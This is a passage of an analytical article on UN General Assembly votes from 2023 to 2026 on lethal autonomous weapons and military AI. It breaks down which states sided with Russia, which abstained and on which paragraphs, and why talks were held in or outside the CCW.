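The history of landmines shows why the military powers matter, since a ban is hard to sustain when it binds only one side in a war. Russia, China and the United States never joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which was negotiated outside the CCW. Ukraine did join, but it announced its withdrawal in 2025 while at war with Russia. Vorontsov noted the withdrawal when he accused Ukraine of using such mines.

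However, including the military powers does not guarantee that they will comply. Russia accepted the CCW's rules on mines and says it observes them. At the 2024 meeting, 46 states expressed deep concern about reports that Russia was violating its CCW obligations in Ukraine.

The argument about military powers also does not justify letting one of them stop the others from negotiating. A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could let negotiations go ahead and then decline to join. It might still fear that a protocol would stigmatise its weapons or shape how others interpret existing law. Those are understandable reasons to block one, but they concern Russia's interests more than whether the rules would work.

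The remaining option for states that want a treaty is to negotiate without its opponents. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare a process outside the CCW because she doubted that Russia and the United States would accept legal limits within it. Russia's refusal to negotiate in Geneva makes such a process more likely.

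## Who sided with Russia, and on what?

Only Belarus and North Korea voted with Russia against Resolution 79/62 as a whole. More states shared Russia's reluctance to hold talks in New York. In the First Committee, 23 other states declined to support the paragraph that set the place and length of the consultations, though eight of them still voted for the resolution. The United States voted for the resolution in 2024 but joined Russia in opposing the next one, in 2025.

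### Belarus and North Korea

Neither Belarus nor North Korea seems to have explained its vote. Reaching Critical Will lists ten explanations of vote on the draft, none from either state, but the list also omits Russia's, so it may be incomplete. The roll calls in the UN General Assembly's committee report are better evidence of what the two objected to.

Belarus voted as Russia did on 17 of the 19 contested paragraphs. Russia opposed the other two, while Belarus abstained. Of these, PP1 recalls the 2023 resolution and PP13 notes the Secretary-General's calls for a treaty. The eight paragraphs Belarus opposed all concern other bodies, meetings outside the CCW or the Assembly's future agenda, so its votes fit an objection to the forum better than Russia's do.

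North Korea voted the same way as Russia on only one paragraph, PP10, which concerns conferences outside the CCW. It abstained on eight others and has no recorded vote on the remaining ten. Absence from the room is unlikely to explain the missing votes, because North Korea voted on nine of the ten paragraphs that Russia opposed and on none of the nine on which Russia abstained. It may have followed Russia's lead on which paragraphs mattered but not wanted to delete most of them. North Korea is not a party to the CCW, so it also had little to gain from keeping the talks there.

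Belarus and North Korea may have voted with Russia out of political loyalty. Belarus is Russia's closest ally, and North Korea signed a mutual defence treaty with Russia in June 2024. But most of Russia's partners did not vote with it. Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, which belong to the same military alliance as Russia and Belarus, all voted yes.

Russia was isolated on LAWS even among states that had co-sponsored another of its arms control drafts. On 6 November 2024, a day after the vote on LAWS, the committee adopted a Russian draft on strengthening arms control treaties by 109 votes to 53, with 14 abstentions. Of that draft's eleven co-sponsors, only Belarus voted against Resolution 79/62 in the plenary. Seven voted for it, China and Nicaragua abstained, and Venezuela did not vote.

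### The fifteen abstainers

Fifteen countries abstained in the plenary, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. Six were in eastern Europe: Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the Baltic states of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Five were in the Middle East: Iran, Israel, Syria, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The others were China, India, Fiji and Nicaragua. Thirteen of the fifteen had also abstained in committee, where Fiji had voted yes and Nicaragua had no recorded vote on the full text.

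The thirteen disagreed about much of the draft, but none voted in committee for OP7 or OP9, the main paragraphs on the New York consultations. Each of the other contested paragraphs had support from at least one of the thirteen, except where noted for states that abstained throughout.

Those states were China, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, which, like Fiji, abstained on all nineteen paragraphs. The consultations are thus the only element that all thirteen declined to endorse, so they are a likely reason for many of the abstentions. But a state can withhold support from a paragraph without caring much about it.

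Nicaragua does not fit this pattern. In committee, it voted for all the paragraphs on the consultations and abstained only on PP2, PP11 and PP12, so its abstention in the plenary must have had some other cause.

### Votes against single paragraphs

Eight states voted against at least one paragraph in committee:

| Paragraph | Content | Against |
|---|---|---|
| PP1 | The 2023 resolution | Russia |
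| PP2 | International law, including human rights law | India |
| PP4 | Dangers of autonomous weapons | India |
| PP9 | Human Rights Council resolution | Belarus, Russia |
| PP10 | Conferences outside the CCW | Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria |
| PP13 | Calls for a legally binding instrument | Poland, Russia |
| OP1 | The Secretary-General's report | Israel |
| OP7, OP8, OP10, OP11 | Purpose, GGE briefing, support and timing of the consultations | Belarus, Poland, Russia |
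| OP9 | Place, length and participants of the consultations | Belarus, Israel, Poland, Russia |
| OP12 | The following year's agenda | Belarus, Russia |

Poland voted against six paragraphs, more than any state except Russia and Belarus, and was the only state to join Russia in voting against PP13. It voted for nine others, including those on human rights law, the dangers of autonomous weapons and conferences outside the CCW. It opposed only the consultations and the mention of a treaty.

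Ukraine and Romania abstained on the six paragraphs that Poland opposed and voted for the other thirteen. Estonia and Latvia abstained on those six and on OP1, while Lithuania abstained on ten paragraphs in all. Canada and South Africa abstained on only the six that Poland opposed but, unlike Ukraine and Romania, voted for the resolution as a whole.

Eight countries supported the resolution but not OP9: Canada, Czechia, Fiji, Italy, Singapore, Slovenia, South Africa and South Korea. Of the paragraphs on the consultations, Italy and Slovenia abstained only on OP9, so they accepted the purpose of the talks but not the arrangements. All eight supported the resolution as a whole despite their doubts about New York, at least in committee.

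The United States voted for eighteen of the nineteen paragraphs, including all those on the consultations, and abstained on preambular paragraph 13. So in 2024 it had reservations about a treaty but was willing to hold talks in New York. France and the United Kingdom voted for all nineteen paragraphs.

The plenary roll call on the full text shows how each state voted, but Reaching Critical Will gives only vote totals for individual paragraphs. Six paragraphs, PP13 and OP7 to OP11, each received one fewer vote against and one more abstention than in committee. Only Russia and Poland had opposed all six in committee, so Poland most likely switched from voting no to abstaining. If so, only Russia voted against PP13 in the plenary, and only Belarus and Israel joined it in voting against OP9.

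### What reasons did the others give?

Five abstainers explained their votes in committee: China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye. Five delegations that voted yes also did so: Egypt, France, Pakistan, South Africa and the United States, which spoke for a group of states.

India called the CCW the appropriate forum, and its abstentions on OP7 and OP9 fit that position. But it voted for OP8, OP10 and OP11, which deal with the GGE chair's briefing, the Secretary-General's help and the timing of the talks. India seems to have objected to creating the consultations but not to the practical arrangements for them.

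India cast the only votes against PP2, on the law that applies to autonomous weapons, and PP4, on their dangers. Neither paragraph deals with where states should meet, so the forum cannot have been India's only concern. India also voted for PP13, so it did not object to the Assembly noting calls for a treaty. Russia voted differently on all three, abstaining on PP2 and PP4 and opposing PP13.

Iran abstained on eighteen paragraphs and opposed only PP10, on conferences outside the CCW. Syria voted the same way on all nineteen. Iran's votes are consistent with its 2023 objection that each subject should stay in its own specialised forum. That position does not obviously serve Iran's own interests, because Iran is not a party to the CCW.

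Israel's objections were more selective. It was the only state to vote against OP1, on the Secretary-General's report, and it also opposed OP9. Unlike Russia and Belarus, however, it voted for OP12, which put LAWS on the following year's agenda.

China and Türkiye abstained on every vote, so their votes cannot be tied to a particular objection. China preferred the CCW as the forum, but that alone does not explain its abstention, because several states that voted yes had the same preference.

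The motives of Poland, Romania, Ukraine and the Baltic states are unclear. Reaching Critical Will lists no individual explanation of vote from any of the six, although some may have belonged to the group for which the United States spoke. General sympathy with Russia is not a credible explanation, because Ukraine was at war with Russia and the other five were supporting Ukraine.

### The votes from 2023 to 2026

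The Assembly has voted on LAWS every year since 2023. The figures give votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Year | First Committee | Plenary |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | – |

Human Rights Watch argued that the "record number" of votes in favour in 2024 showed the urgent need to negotiate a treaty, although a yes vote was not a vote for a treaty. Much of the increase from 152 to 166 came from more states taking part in the plenary vote, 184 in 2024 compared with 167 in 2023. The share voting yes fell from 91 to 90 percent, and the number of yes votes in committee fell by three.

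The countries siding with Russia changed between the first two votes. In the 2023 plenary, Belarus, India and Mali voted no with Russia, while North Korea abstained. A year later, Mali voted yes, India abstained and North Korea voted no. Only Belarus opposed both resolutions alongside Russia. India moved from opposition to abstention even though the 2024 text went further than the 2023 one by creating the consultations, a step India had reservations about.

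The plenary adopted the third resolution, 80/57, on 1 December 2025, according to the UN General Assembly. Votes against rose from three in 2024 to six, and abstentions fell from fifteen to seven, so at least eight of the 2024 abstainers must have voted differently or stayed away.

The most important change was that the United States joined Russia, which again voted no. The other four opponents were probably Belarus, Burundi, Israel and North Korea. Belarus had opposed both earlier resolutions, and the other three voted no with Russia and the United States on a separate military AI resolution in the same session.

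Russia could not object to the 2025 text on quite the same grounds as before, because the text directed the work to the CCW, the forum Russia prefers. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the text called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The reference to negotiations was probably an obstacle for Russia, since it resisted the same word at the review conference a year later.

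In the autumn of 2026, 163 states supported a further resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. This was apparently the committee vote, because the figure had appeared by 30 October and the plenary normally votes in December. No plenary result seems to have been reported by early December. Support in committee was seven votes higher than in 2025 and close to its 2023 level, so American opposition in 2025 had not led to a wider loss of support.

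### Military AI

Russia also voted against L.43, the 2024 draft on military AI, joined only by North Korea. The committee adopted the draft by 165 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The plenary later adopted it by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will.

Belarus did not vote against L.43, the draft on military AI, which suggests that it does not simply copy Russia. The draft also met less resistance than the one on LAWS. At least seven of the thirteen states that had abstained on LAWS in committee did not abstain on military AI, so their reasons for abstaining applied less strongly, or not at all, to the wider subject.

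Russia, Iran and Israel asked for votes on the draft, and the committee voted separately on thirteen of its paragraphs. No paragraph drew more than two votes against, and six drew none. Russia's objections to the Assembly's work on military AI thus had even less support than its objections to the New York consultations, which Poland and Israel had partly shared.

The opposition grew in 2025. The plenary adopted a new resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no. The United States had supported the 2024 resolution, but its delegation now warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports. The delegation was explaining its vote on military AI, so the United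 States may have had a different reason for voting against the resolution on LAWS.

The main new element of the 2025 text was three days of informal exchanges in 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the Netherlands told the First Committee that these would take place in Geneva and that 63 states had already co-sponsored the draft. Russia voted against these talks too, although they would not be in New York. They would still be outside the CCW, so its vote is consistent with wanting to keep discussions of military technology in bodies that decide by consensus.
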